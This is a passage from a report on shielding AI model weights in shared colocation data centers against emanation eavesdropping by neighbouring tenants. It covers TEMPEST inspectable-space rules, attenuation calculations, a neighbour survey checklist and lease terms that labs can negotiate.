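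The companion work may fill the gap. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) includes facility construction, power and physical security among the topics for the July workshop. Guo and Tomlinson took public comments until 25 September, and the document's history lists only the July draft (NIST, 2026).

Security Level 5 comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND that lists 38 ways to attack a lab and defines five security levels. *Picking AI's Brain*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, uses categories that appear to follow RAND's. It places side-channel attacks under "nontrivial access to data or networks" and describes them as a way to steal the key that gives access to the weights. Stealing a key fits the experimental evidence better than a neighbour recording a whole model through the wall.

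RAND's more recent *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for serving models, and argues that developers could build them now with proven technology. The facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, so the design is of limited help to a company that wants to rent a private suite and update its models every few weeks.

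### What US law requires

A private lab with no classified work probably has no general legal duty to control emanations in the United States. Jaikaran and Benson could not find a uniform federal policy on reducing TEMPEST risks, even for federal agencies, or a federal statute aimed at reducing those risks across consumer goods or manufactured equipment. Regulators have some related powers, and the Federal Trade Commission has taken action against companies that failed to encrypt customer data. But encryption does not protect model weights once an accelerator has to decrypt them.

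Government contracts can change this. A 1981 policy made federal agency heads responsible for their contractors' compliance on emanations, and the Defense Department's purchasing rules still mention TEMPEST, though Jaikaran and Benson found it unclear how far anyone applies or enforces either. The essential requirement in a US military review checklist, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026), is that somebody has considered the risk and documented it. Where TEMPEST applies, a Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority must also evaluate the site, and the organisation must carry out the recommended countermeasures. Private labs could sensibly follow the same order and assess a site before buying any shielding.

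In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that restricted where companies could store model weights and set safeguards for the data centers that held them. One safeguard, according to Shah and Feldman, was to host weights on separate servers from other companies' data. They describe the rule as "effectively dead", along with a 2024 proposal that would have made American cloud providers verify who was using their servers to train AI.

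Neither measure would have done much about emanations in a shared building. A lab that put its own server in a cage beside an unrelated tenant's would already have met the separate-server condition. The 2024 proposal covered customers of cloud providers, so it apparently would not have covered a neighbour who brought their own machines. Shah and Feldman also report that in early 2026 the Trump administration shelved a draft restriction on Chinese equipment in American data centers.

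Labs also have no obvious public body to ask for advice. The United States does not designate data centers as critical infrastructure, and American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues that this leaves no federal agency responsible for analysing new risks to them.

### Protecting the space early or spending elsewhere first

The best argument for acting now is that buildings take years to plan and are hard to alter, which is why Thiergart and colleagues limited their first draft to measures with long lead times. They want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to do so within six months of deciding to. Six months might be enough to change passwords, software and staffing rules, but probably not to enclose a working data hall in shielding and rebuild its power supply, particularly if the landlord owns the walls and other tenants use the same electrical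 plant. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the default path, labs will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research.

Government guidance supports early planning even where the threat is uncertain. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, tells agencies to assess emanation threats as early as possible in a project because later changes always cost more. IAPS makes the same point about AI data center security in general.

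A lab is also less likely to notice someone listening to its emanations than an intruder on its network, because the listener need not touch the lab's equipment or leave any trace on it. Jaikaran and Benson give this as a reason a foreign intelligence service might sometimes prefer the method. A lab that waits for an incident before paying for protection could lose its keys without ever detecting one.

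However, attackers have much easier ways in than collecting emanations. Jaikaran and Benson write that ordinary cyberattacks are so successful that they remove the need for indirect collection in all but the most unusual circumstances. RAND's 2024 report gives many examples. A group that included teenagers used deception and similar techniques to reach sensitive information at Microsoft and Nvidia. A service for getting past multifactor authentication reportedly cost $400 a month. Attackers also got into the retailer Target through a heating and ventilation contractor with access to its network, a precedent that colocation tenants should take seriously. A successful cyberattack on an AI lab could yield an exact copy of the weights, while the best radio experiment so far has produced a ranked list of guesses for single weights.

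Some labs may also have simpler security problems to solve. In *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were still sometimes stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this would probably become rarer. Shielding the data hall does not protect those copies.

Defenses against hardware tampering also compete for the same money. Shah and Feldman worry about shared buildings mainly because a tenant or technician could plant surveillance equipment nearby, or swap a component for one altered to send information elsewhere. They note that short-term contractors often handle routine maintenance and replace servers constantly. IAPS adds that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before installation. These attacks need physical access or a compromised supplier, but they don't require picking a faint signal out of the noise of a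 data hall.

Shah and Feldman give no example of such an attack on an AI lab, so the case for putting tampering first also rests more on plausibility than on known incidents. A practical advantage of putting it first is that measures against tampering often help against emanations, because a device planted beside a rack could itself be a receiver. Controlling who enters the adjoining room and inspecting it regularly makes both attacks harder. Shielded racks would weaken radio signals from the machines, and perhaps from a planted transmitter, but would not stop a technician from replacing a part.

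As another reason for delay, Jaikaran and Benson suggest that cloud computing has the side benefit of reducing TEMPEST risks, because many machines running at once mask one another and because data centers are distant and hardened. This reason is weaker in a shared building. Masking may well help there, but the data center's distance from the public road doesn't protect against a tenant in the next cage.

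The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because one is mostly concerned with construction and the other with the likely order of attacks. A lab can reconcile them by separating decisions that are hard to reverse from those it can postpone. Before signing the lease, it has to choose the building, find out who is on the other side of the wall and secure the right to add shielding later. These steps cost little compared with the shielding itself, which most labs can postpone until networks, staff access and hardware checks are in good order.

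A lab with a few racks on a one-year lease can move if new evidence shows a greater risk of leakage, but a lab that is signing for 20 years and expects to run covered models there should settle the emanation requirements during design. If it is aiming for SL5, it should budget for shielded racks and dedicated power conditioning from the start, because an attacker with $1 billion will look for another route once the lab has blocked the easy ones.

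### Evidence that would change the order of spending

Emanations would deserve high priority if researchers, in even one good experiment, recovered a working key from a data-center GPU or a key server in a closed rack, from the distance of a neighbouring cage and with other machines running. A documented case of an intelligence service doing this would be even stronger evidence. Evidence that labs had closed the easier routes would also strengthen the case for shielding, for example if skilled outside testers repeatedly failed to steal weights through networks, staff and suppliers.

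The case for waiting would be stronger if a capable team used sensitive equipment to measure leakage in several working halls, published its methods, and found no useful signal beyond the rack or on the shared power line. Chips with independently tested protection against leakage would also strengthen it. The argument from long construction times would be much weaker if a landlord showed that it could fit shielded racks and separate power conditioning in an occupied hall within six months.

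The lack of public incidents is weak evidence for either side. Jaikaran and Benson point out that much about TEMPEST remains classified and that outsiders know little about how much skill a real attack takes or how well laboratory demonstrations work in the field. IAPS notes that independent researchers struggle to study AI hardware because its designs are proprietary. A lab with access to government specialists should ask them whether they have seen this kind of collection against data centers, since the answer could be more informative than all the published literature.

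## Testing a claim to inspectable space among other tenants

A lab that wants emanation protection has to work out how much of the building around its racks counts as inspectable space. In an ordinary colocation suite with unknown neighbours, that space usually ends at the shared wall, because the lab can't search the room beyond it and an eavesdropper could work there for months with little risk of discovery. Shielding can make up for the missing distance for radio signals. Inspection rights help less, because a contract is unlikely to let the lab open a neighbour's racks.

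### Practicality and legal authority

Under the official definition, an area is inspectable space if it passes either of two tests, impractical interception or legal authority. The U.S. Air Force's *Emission Security Countermeasures Reviews* (2001), also known as Air Force Manual 33-214, Volume 2, gives the fullest public explanation of both tests. It tells a base's security office how to draw the boundary on a map for a Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority to check. The boundary also extends up and down, so an unknown tenant upstairs can make a suite fail even if it has an empty corridor on every side.

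To judge whether eavesdropping is practical, the planner imagines managing a spy with good technical training and three to five years of experience. The spy has receivers, an oscilloscope and recorders that are expensive but not specially built. The planner then asks how much risk they would take with the spy. The Air Force thinks it extremely unlikely that a manager would send one onto a military base, where the spy would have to get very close to the target. The boundary of inspectable space marks the area where the chance of discovery is high enough to deter an adversary, even though it does not physically stop anyone from listening. Exposed ground outside the fence may therefore qualify if an eavesdropper there would be too easy to spot.

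The authority test is simple on American bases at home, where the US government can search whatever it likes. Abroad, American staff may have to inspect jointly with the host nation's security staff, which the Air Force accepts. Where an area is closed to Americans or open only by arrangement, the Air Force considers it accessible if they can get in with less than an hour's notice, and doesn't count it as inspectable space if they need to give more. The manual doesn't explain the one-hour limit, but a longer warning would presumably give an eavesdropper time to switch off the equipment and remove it.

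The wording of the authority test has become stricter over time. In 1995, NSA referred to authority to "identify and/or remove" a potential interception, and the Air Force used "or" in 2001. The current definition in NIST's glossary uses "identify and remove". A US military checklist that cites a 2014 NSA memorandum goes further, requiring that the authority "exists and is exercised". No public document seems to explain these changes, so they may just be tidier drafting. Read literally, though, the checklist would exclude a right of inspection that nobody uses.

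### Why a neighbouring tenant defeats both tests

The Air Force's operative would struggle to explain a set of receivers on a military base, but a colocation tenant doesn't have to explain its equipment. Like every other tenant, it signs a contract, installs a rack of electronics, locks the door and leaves the rack running day and night. The equipment on the Air Force's list would fit in a cabinet or two. No one has to stay in the building, so the spy manager would be risking some equipment and a year's rent rather than an operative.

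A long lease also helps a tenant with weak signals, because the tenant can record for as long as it lasts, while an operative outside a fence may have only hours before somebody notices. The radio experiments on GPUs needed hundreds of thousands or millions of recordings, and a neighbouring tenant is one of the few outsiders with time to collect them.

NSA's 1995 guidance covers the risk that someone in a less restricted part of a government premises might use instruments to pick up highly restricted intelligence material from elsewhere on the premises. NSA thought this unlikely because only Americans with security clearances could get in. In a colocation building, however, anyone who passes the landlord's checks on new customers can get in.

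A landlord's guards, badge readers and alarms have some value. The Department of Defense's *UFC 4-010-05* (2023), a design guide for secure rooms, counts a building with its own access, elevator and stairwell controls as one way to achieve "security in depth", meaning extra layers that make guards more likely to detect an intruder in time. But these layers protect against people who have no business in the building, whereas a neighbouring tenant has a badge to enter it.

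The claim also does poorly on the authority test, because a private lab generally has no power to search another company's premises. If it suspects a receiver next door, it can complain to the landlord or the police, but they will probably want evidence, and passive listening leaves very little. The landlord may be able to enter the neighbour's suite to deal with a fire or a water leak, but that is much narrower than a right to open the neighbour's servers. From the outside, a receiver in a closed metal case can look like any other machine.

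A lab could also argue that interception is impractical because no published experiment has recovered keys or weights from a neighbouring rack. This is a reasonable argument against spending much on protection, but a poor basis for claiming inspectable space, because the Air Force judges the space by an eavesdropper's risk of discovery and separately rates how strongly each type of equipment radiates. A lab that believes its servers leak very little should have them tested and claim a better equipment rating. If it claimed inspectable space instead, it could install a new generation of accelerators two years later and keep the claim without measuring anything.

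### Inspection rights written into a contract

Some landlords might offer to write inspection rights into their leases, which would arguably satisfy the authority test. The Air Force accepts joint inspections with a host nation's security staff, so the occupant doesn't need to hold all the authority itself. Having a landlord's guard enter a suite with the lab's inspector seems similar, and a court can enforce a contract.

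The comparison fails because a host government can order its own people to open a door, whereas a landlord can do only what the neighbour's lease allows, and the lab is not a party to that lease. To pass a strict reading of the test, the inspection right would have to cover the inside of the neighbour's equipment as well as the room, apply at any hour with less than an hour's notice, and let the inspectors remove a suspicious device. Somebody would also have to use the right regularly. A clause that allows entry on 24 hours' notice does not meet the one-hour rule.

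Few neighbours with anything to protect would agree to such terms. A bank or a rival AI company would not want a stranger opening servers that hold its customers' data, and would probably demand the same right in return. The lab could hardly let a neighbour's inspector examine machines that hold unencrypted weights.

Contracts are more useful for the parts of the building that the landlord controls, such as corridors, plant rooms, the roof and vacant suites. If the lab and a guard can enter these areas within the hour, and regularly do, the lab has a reasonable case for counting them as inspectable space. That space then extends until it reaches another tenant. It shrinks if the landlord lets a vacant suite, and the U.S. Air Force requires a new review whenever its size changes. A lab that rents the adjoining suite avoids much of this uncertainty.

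The US government puts some secure rooms in buildings it shares with others. It calls a room approved for the most restricted intelligence material a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) includes a TEMPEST checklist applicants must complete. In a multi-storey building that the government does not entirely control, the applicant must name the occupants of the same floor and of the floors above and below, and identify any foreign nationals. The applicant must also list the non-government organisations on the other side of any common wall. Under a separate item, the applicant must list areas within 100 metres that foreign nationals occupy or foreign companies control, if the SCIF's staff cannot readily enter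 them.

A shared wall therefore doesn't automatically disqualify a site, even for intelligence material. The specialist who reviews the checklist can consider who the neighbours are and what they might want. An AI lab can't make that judgement if its landlord won't name the neighbours.

### The zone table and what walls are worth

Once the lab has drawn the boundary, it can measure the distance from its RED equipment to the nearest point it cannot inspect. NSA's 1995 guidance combines that distance with a rating for the equipment. The table below gives the recommended separation between RED processors and nearby BLACK lines, and shows where NSA warns that an installation may still create TEMPEST hazards.

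| Equipment | Facility zone A: under 20 m | Facility zone B: 20 to 100 m | Facility zone C: over 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the strictest emission limit (Level I) | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Meets Level II | 1 m, possible hazard | 1 m | 1 m |
| Meets Level III, or has no rating | 1 m, possible hazard | 1 m, possible hazard | 1 m |

The separations look much the same across the table, but they apply to more things at a poorly protected site. In zone A, installers also have to keep RED processors away from BLACK equipment, BLACK power lines and any pipes or ducts that leave the inspectable space. In zone C, the separations apply mainly to signal lines that leave the space or connect to a radio transmitter.

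Commercial AI servers normally belong in the bottom row, because their makers don't test them against TEMPEST limits. In the U.S. Air Force version of the table, Level I equipment needs about 1 metre of protected space, Level II equipment needs up to 20 metres, and equipment in the bottom row needs 20 to 100 metres. An unrated server in a zone A suite may therefore need several times more protected space than it has.

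For zone A, NSA also warned that additional precautions may be necessary if the inspectable space is under 8 metres or if "common wall situations exist". Nearly every cage and private suite beside unknown tenants is a common wall facility, and many will also have less than 8 metres of inspectable space. The guidance doesn't list the precautions but refers the reader to a Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority. It also warns government projects not to commit money until that specialist agrees, since they might otherwise buy expensive protection they don't need or omit protection they do need.

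Walls and floors can improve the rating. Engineers measure how much a barrier weakens a signal, its attenuation, in decibels (dB). A loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth of the power, and a loss of 20 dB leaves a hundredth. In open air, moving ten times farther away also costs 20 dB, so it's possible to convert a wall into extra distance:

equivalent distance = actual distance × 10^(attenuation in dB ÷ 20)

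The Air Force estimates that cinder block or brick provides about 4 dB of attenuation, an 8-inch (20-centimetre) reinforced concrete wall about 12 dB, and a floor or ceiling of concrete poured over a steel pan about 20 dB. It treats facility zones as 16 dB apart, so the concrete floor raises the rating by one zone in that direction, while cinder block adds only a quarter of a zone. The 16 dB figure is approximate, since a signal in open air weakens by 14 dB between 20 and 100 metres.

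### Shielding as a substitute for distance

Shielding protects against an unknown neighbour better than an inspection clause does, at least for radio signals. To rate a site by measurement, surveyors following NSA's guidance test how well radio signals pass through the structure in four frequency bands between 10 and 1,000 megahertz, and compare the results with those from antennas 20 metres apart in an open field. NSA suggests shielding the whole facility, and treating every power, signal and utility line that passes through the shield, when a system is so large and complex that protecting each machine would be impossible or far too expensive. That description fits a large AI cluster well, though NSA advises a thorough cost comparison first.

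A well-shielded suite could therefore earn a zone C rating even with another tenant on the other side of the wall. It would still be a common wall facility, however, and the lab would have gained no inspectable space. If a door seal wears out or a contractor drills a hole for a cable, a site with 100 metres of controlled ground is still protected by distance, but the suite may have only a few metres and a cinder block wall. The lab would need to retest the shield regularly and supervise anyone who works on it, including people working from the neighbour's side.

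The 1995 survey method may also miss important signals from modern hardware. Its highest test frequency is 1,000 megahertz, and current GPU clocks commonly run at about twice that or more. A lab that commissions measurements should also ask for tests at higher frequencies. Radio shielding alone does not reduce the ripple on a shared power line, and a shielded room is not necessarily soundproof.

Recent government practice suggests that shielding rented space is feasible but slow. In *Leasing SCIF Space*, a law firm alert for landlords and defence contractors, Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) describe a 2025 update to ICD 705 that requires radio shielding in a SCIF's walls, ceilings and doors. They expect many existing rooms to need a complete rebuild. The tenant may need the landlord's consent, and may also need somewhere else to work because the room can't be used during the renovation.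 Accreditation typically takes another 12 to 18 months, although a private lab with no classified work would not need it. According to SIA (2026), a trade association for the security industry, a January 2025 memorandum gives all SCIFs until the end of 2028 to meet the directive.

A suite advertised as "built to SCIF standards" may still offer less than an SL5 lab wants. In Compliance Magazine reports that the construction methods recommended under ICD 705 do not achieve the radio shielding required by NSA specification 94-106, which the SL5 draft applies to rack enclosures. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center also warns that manufacturers' claims to meet SCIF standards may be inaccurate. The lab should ask for measurements taken in the finished room, with the doors, cables and cooling pipes in place.

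### An invented building

In this hypothetical example, a lab rents a private suite on the second floor of a colocation building. To the east, an unknown tenant can come within 3 metres of the lab's racks, on the other side of a cinder block wall. Other tenants work 6 metres above the racks, on a steel-pan concrete floor. The site fence is 40 metres to the west. The example assumes that no other direction, including down, is weaker than the east.

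| Direction | Actual distance | Barrier | Equivalent distance | Zone in that direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 3 m | Cinder block, about 4 dB | 4.8 m | A, and under 8 m |
| Above | 6 m | Steel-pan concrete, about 20 dB | 60 m | B |
| West | 40 m | None counted | 40 m | B |

The Air Force bases the choice of countermeasures on the minimum inspectable space, because an eavesdropper can choose the best side to listen from. The suite is therefore in zone A. Both of NSA's extra warnings apply, since the equivalent distance is under 8 metres and there is a common wall. Because the lab's servers are unrated, the suite falls in the bottom-left cell of the zone table, where the U.S. Air Force version warns of "serious TEMPEST hazards". By the same arithmetic, a receiver in the eastern suite would collect about 18 times as much power as one 20 metres away in open air, and over 400 times as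 much as one at 100 metres.

Even the 40 metres to the west may be an overestimate. Other tenants probably park in the yard, and the lab has no authority there unless the landlord grants it. If nobody patrols the yard or can search vehicles there, the inspectable space on that side might end at the outer wall.

Moving the racks away from the eastern wall would help, but it would mean paying for empty floor. A gap of just over 5 metres to the neighbour would raise the equivalent distance to 8 metres, and reaching zone B would take a gap of nearly 13 metres. If the racks stayed where they were, the eastern barrier would need to provide about 16.5 dB for zone B and 30.5 dB for zone C. Purpose-built shielding should achieve either figure, though the wall would still be shared.

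The lab shouldn't place much weight on the figures for concrete, because the Air Force's numbers are inconsistent. The same paragraph gives about 12 dB for an 8-inch reinforced concrete wall and a nominal 20 dB for 6 inches of reinforced concrete, but the thicker wall should weaken a signal more. The two figures might come from different frequencies or types of construction, or one might be a mistake.

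The choice of figure could change a real building's rating. If the eastern wall were reinforced concrete, its 3 metres would be equivalent to 12 metres at 12 dB, which is zone A, or 30 metres at 20 dB, which is zone B. Using 12 dB for the floor above would reduce its equivalent distance from 60 metres to 24, only just enough for zone B. When the rating depends on which figure the lab picks, the lab needs to measure the attenuation.

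The calculation is also unreliable very close to the source. The rule that power falls with the square of the distance works well when the receiver is far away relative to the size of the source. The signal may weaken differently three metres from a row of racks that is several metres long, so the 4.8 metres is only a rough guide. Doors, vents and gaps around cables can make a wall much leakier than its material suggests. The calculation covers only radiated signals, so it leaves out anything that follows a power line, cable or pipe through the wall.

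### Newer rules and what the public can see

The two main texts are NSA's guidance, which is 31 years old, and the Air Force manual written to implement it, which is 25. NSA's guidance was an official-use document that the agency released after a freedom of information appeal. An NSA memorandum with the same title, *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (CNSSAM TEMPEST/1-13), followed on 17 January 2014. It has probably replaced the 1995 version, although no public source seems to confirm this outright. The US military checklist still cited the 2014 memorandum as its authority in December 2025, but no public copy of it appears to exist.

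Parts of the newer guidance appear in other documents. NIST adapted its definition of inspectable space from the 2014 memorandum. The military checklist requires 30 centimetres between RED equipment and BLACK wires that leave the inspectable space directly, though the specialist may require more. The 1995 guidance recommended half a metre to a metre. Some of the numbers may therefore have changed since 1995, and the zone table may have too.

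The U.S. Air Force has also reorganised its rules. Under the later *AFSSI 7700*, the aim is still to contain emanations within an inspectable space. It is unclear from public documents whether the spy manager and the one-hour rule are still in force.

The policy that decides when a site needs countermeasures is harder to examine. STIG Viewer's copy of the June 2026 checklist cites a national policy and an instruction for facilities, both from 2004 and since amended. NSA's 1995 reference list marks the earlier versions of both as confidential, along with the emission limits used for the equipment ratings. According to the checklist, the need for countermeasures depends on location and classification level, and TEMPEST considerations apply to every site outside the continental United States but only to selected sites inside it. Some American government offices that share a wall with a neighbor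 may therefore need no countermeasures. A lab can't safely rely on the same exemption because it doesn't know the threat assessment behind it.

A lab also cannot learn much from a government tenant in the same building. The Department of Defense treats TEMPEST vulnerabilities and recommended countermeasures as at least Confidential once they are linked to a physical location, so neither the tenant nor the landlord could share the tenant's TEMPEST review with the lab.

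In government, Certified TEMPEST Technical Authorities define the inspectable space, but a private lab usually has no access to one. It can still calculate the space, but whoever approves the lease should treat the result as the lab's own estimate under the 1995 and 2001 criteria. A lab with government contracts could ask its agency whether a specialist would check the estimate against the 2014 memorandum.

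## Identifying the neighbours and securing rights in the lease

A lab can measure distances and walls itself, but it usually depends on the landlord to learn who occupies the rest of the building, and landlords have several reasons not to answer. The lab has the most bargaining power before it signs the lease, so it should complete as much of the survey as it can by then and use the lease to secure the information and control it will need later.

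### The survey, in order

The best public template is ODNI's *SCIF TEMPEST Checklist*, a seven-page form from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) for organisations that want approval for a SCIF. It starts with the land around the building and works inwards. A colocation tenant could adapt it as follows:

1. Draw the site to scale and mark the distance from the suite to the nearest limit of the inspectable space.
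2. Mark every area within 100 metres that a foreign company controls or foreign nationals occupy, if the lab's staff cannot readily enter it.
3. Get a plan of the entire floor and name the occupant of each space on it.
4. Name the occupants of the floors above and below.
5. List every outside organisation that shares a wall with the suite.
6. Mark the position, make and model of the RED equipment.
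7. Trace every line, cable, duct and pipe that leaves the suite, including telephone, alarm and power wiring.
8. Note any radio transmitter or receiver in the suite or within three metres of its outer wall.
9. Describe the walls, floor, ceiling and windows, along with any shielding or filters already in place.

Steps 3 and 4 apply even in buildings where the landlord is the federal government's own General Services Administration (GSA). A federal agency in one of them still has to identify the company upstairs by name, so a private lab should get its neighbours' names too, even if the landlord has a good reputation.

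Step 2 needs the most adapting, because the form focuses on foreign intelligence services and a lab may also worry about competitors. The lab should ask who controls each company. The nationality of individual employees is less useful, and the landlord probably can't share it anyway. The 100 metres can also extend beyond the landlord's property. Shah and Feldman report that in 2024 the US government closed a data facility in Wyoming because it had Chinese owners, was close to a nuclear missile base and raised fears of surveillance. A lab can't remove a neighbour, so it needs to check the surrounding plots before it commits.

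Step 7 of the form requires much less detail about fibre than about copper, presumably because glass does not conduct electricity. For each copper or coaxial line, the applicant must state where it goes, what it connects to outside and whether it has a filter. A tenant can trace these lines only as far as its own wall unless the landlord opens the risers and electrical rooms.

Step 8 matters because a transmitter can pick up a weak RED signal and broadcast it much farther. The U.S. Air Force requires 2 to 10 metres between fixed transmitters and RED equipment, depending on how strongly the equipment radiates. A neighbour's radio equipment on the other side of a thin wall could easily be closer than that.

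For step 9, the lab should look at the construction itself and ignore product names. Switch's *Colocation Facilities Agreement*, which the data center operator signed with the file-storage company Box in 2011, places the customer's racks in a "T-SCIF", where the T stands for thermal. The structure only keeps hot exhaust air away from other customers. ODNI's form also has a question about the distance between the true floor and any false floor, and likewise for ceilings. In a data hall, a wall that stops at the raised floor leaves an open passage beneath it to the neighbour's space.

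The lab should record who supplied each answer and when. If the landlord does not answer, the lab should plan as if the space has an unknown occupant that the lab cannot inspect.

### Why a landlord may not answer

Many tenants do not want their neighbours to know who they are. Property lawyers Bishop and Kuschel (2026) write in *Data Center Lease Considerations* that data center tenants often want to hide their identity from the public and sometimes set very specific rules about who may learn it. AI companies do this too. In May 2026 the developer Hut 8 announced a 15-year lease for a Texas campus but declined to name the tenant (Bloomberg Law, *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center for at Least $9.8 Billion*, 2026). The tenant will use the site for AI training and inference (The Next Web, *Hut 8 signs a 15-year, $9.8bn lease for the first phase*).

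If a lab asks for its neighbours' names, they will probably ask for its name in return, and an eavesdropper who knows where the lab keeps its racks knows which suite to rent. A law firm could avoid this problem by comparing the two lists in confidence and reporting only whether there is a conflict.

Even a correct tenant name may not identify who owns the equipment next door. In the *Turn Key Datacenter Lease* (2009), Equinix, itself a colocation company, leased two suites on the eighth floor of 350 East Cermak, a multi-tenant data center in Chicago, from a subsidiary of Digital Realty. Equinix may place its customers' equipment in those suites without the landlord's consent, as long as it provides a list of those customers. A neighbouring lab could therefore correctly record "Equinix" on its survey without knowing whose servers were in the suites.

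Operators have different rules about reselling space. H5 Data Centers' *Master Services Agreement* (2024) lets a customer resell its space after notifying H5 in writing, and requires the customer to name its clients only if H5 asks. Cologix's standard form (2025) forbids resale without the operator's written consent. A lab should ask which rule applies to its neighbours, since their contracts matter more here than its own.

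Data center companies routinely sign leases through subsidiaries with uninformative names, such as APLD ELN-02 C LLC, the landlord in a lease attached to Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025). There can also be several layers of tenants. At a Texas site described in TeraWulf's *Form 10-K*, Aligned owns the property and leases part of it to a second company, which sublets to Fluidstack, an AI cloud provider. Fluidstack's own customers would be a fourth layer. H5 likewise warns its customers that it may be a tenant in the building and not the owner. A hostile neighbour could use the same arrangements, so the lab needs the name of each neighbour's ultimate parent and should check it independently.

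Even a complete list of tenants leaves out other people who enter the building. The U.S. Air Force tells its reviewers to consider cleaners, vending-machine staff, and telephone and power technicians, as well as the guards assigned to watch them. The landlord in the Equinix lease keeps a list of pre-approved contractors, and a lab could reasonably ask to see such a list. The lab would then know which firms to expect, but not which workers they will send.

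Public records can identify some neighbours. Companies listed on a US stock exchange sometimes have to publish important contracts through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Equinix lease became public this way, including its suite numbers, despite its confidentiality clause. Land records are less likely to help. Bishop and Kuschel write that data center tenants often want to record a short notice of their lease, but the Equinix and Switch contracts both forbid the customer to do so. A search may therefore identify a large neighbour, but it will probably miss a small company with two racks.

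### What real contracts provide

The Equinix, Switch and H5 contracts come from SEC filings. They are a small American sample, and the first two are well over a decade old, but they cover most of the terms a lab needs to look for.

| Term | Equinix lease, 2009 | Switch agreement, 2011 | H5 Data Centers agreement, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Covers the lease terms, with exceptions for valid business and legal purposes | Covers the agreement and the technical details of the customer's installation | Covers business information, but H5 may name the customer in its marketing |
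| Landlord entry | At any reasonable time, with reasonable notice except in emergencies | No stated limit, though Switch promises not to seek access to the customer's information | No stated limit, and staff may fit missing rack panels without notice |
| Inspection by the customer | Maintenance records and equipment, up to twice a year | None stated | None stated |
| Relocation | Landlord may not move the tenant | On 30 days' notice, or sooner in an emergency | When "necessary", with no stated notice period |
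| Subletting and transfer | Customers' equipment allowed without consent; most subletting needs consent | Transfer needs consent, except in a merger, acquisition or financing | Resale allowed on written notice; transfer needs consent |
| Early exit | After long or repeated outages, or serious damage | After an uncured breach, or an outside event lasting over 30 days | After an uncured breach, or at any time if the customer pays for all remaining months |

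None of the three promises the customer anything about its neighbours. In the Equinix lease, the landlord keeps an "absolute right" to let space to whomever it likes, and Equinix, as tenant, agrees that it is not relying on any particular type or number of other tenants. The landlord also accepts no responsibility if another tenant damages Equinix's equipment or interrupts its work. H5 Data Centers has its customers acknowledge that the shared space is "not secure from others with authorized access". H5 also need not enforce its house rules, so a lab could not use the contract to make H5 act against a neighbour that broke them.

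The confidentiality clauses leave landlords more freedom to identify tenants than they may admit. A landlord with Equinix's contract could argue that another tenant's security review is a valid business purpose. H5 could hardly claim that it must hide a customer's name when it is free to publish that name on its website, although the permission does not cover the customer's own clients. When a landlord refuses to identify a neighbour, the lab should ask which clause prevents it. The lab should also strike out any marketing permission in its own contract.

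A landlord's right of entry could help or harm the lab. Equinix's landlord keeps keys to every door and may enter for any purpose it considers reasonable. If the neighbours have signed the same clause, the landlord could enter their suites to look for suspicious equipment, though the clause gives it no right to open their servers. The landlord could also enter the lab's suite. The clause covers the landlord's agents too, and a neighbour might persuade the landlord to treat the neighbour's inspector as an agent.

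Switch and H5 both state that the customer is not a tenant. The customer receives only a licence to install equipment, and H5 describes its licence as non-exclusive and revocable. This weakens a lab's legal authority even inside its own cage. A lab that wants to count the cage as inspectable space should ask for a lease, or at least for exclusive possession in writing.

A provider's facility rules can also undermine a well-negotiated contract. Cologix, for example, may amend its rules, and customers must comply within 30 days of written notice. Rights that affect emanations belong in the signed agreement, with a sentence stating that they override the rules.

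### Rights to negotiate

A landlord can grant most useful rights without asking anyone else in the building. The exceptions are rights involving anything other tenants have kept private or already control.

| Right | What it achieves | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Names of adjacent occupants | Lets the lab judge who might listen | Landlord, plus existing neighbours whose contracts protect their identity |
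| Notice of changes | Tells the lab when to repeat its review | Landlord for its own customers; neighbours for the companies they let in |
| First refusal on adjoining space | Gives the lab a chance to keep a stranger out | Landlord, unless another tenant already has an option on the space |
| Empty buffer space | Adds distance and may remove a shared wall | Landlord, if the space is vacant |
| Joint inspection | Supports a claim to corridors, plant rooms and vacant suites | Landlord for those areas; each neighbour for its own suite |
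| Escorted landlord access | Stops staff and contractors from being alone with RED equipment | Landlord |
| No relocation | Preserves the distances the lab has measured | Landlord |
| Right to leave | Frees the lab from a neighbour it cannot accept | Landlord, and perhaps its lender |

The landlord can make consent to disclosure a condition of every new contract, which solves the disclosure problem for future neighbours. Existing neighbours may refuse, but the landlord could still confirm in writing, without naming them, that no adjacent occupant is, for example, a competitor of the lab or under sanctions. The Applied Digital filing includes a lease that could serve as a model. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, leased a building with six data halls, and the lease defines an "Acceptable Counterparty" in a way that excludes CoreWeave's competitors, companies under sanctions and opponents in major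 litigation. The definition applies to companies that might acquire the property or the lease, but a lab could ask for similar wording about adjacent tenants. The landlord's confirmation should also cover the tenants' own customers, or state that the landlord does not know who they are.

The notice clause should require the landlord to notify the lab before signing a new neighbour's lease or letting anyone into the space, whichever comes first. CoreWeave's lease lets it enter a hall to inspect it and begin work before the term officially starts. If the lab is notified only on the first day of a neighbour's term, that neighbour's contractors may already have been on the other side of the wall for weeks.

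Corporate takeovers are harder to cover because the landlord may find out late. Equinix may transfer its lease to an affiliate or an acquirer, and must tell the landlord only afterwards, within 20 days under one clause and 30 under another. In such cases, a landlord can promise only to pass the news on promptly.

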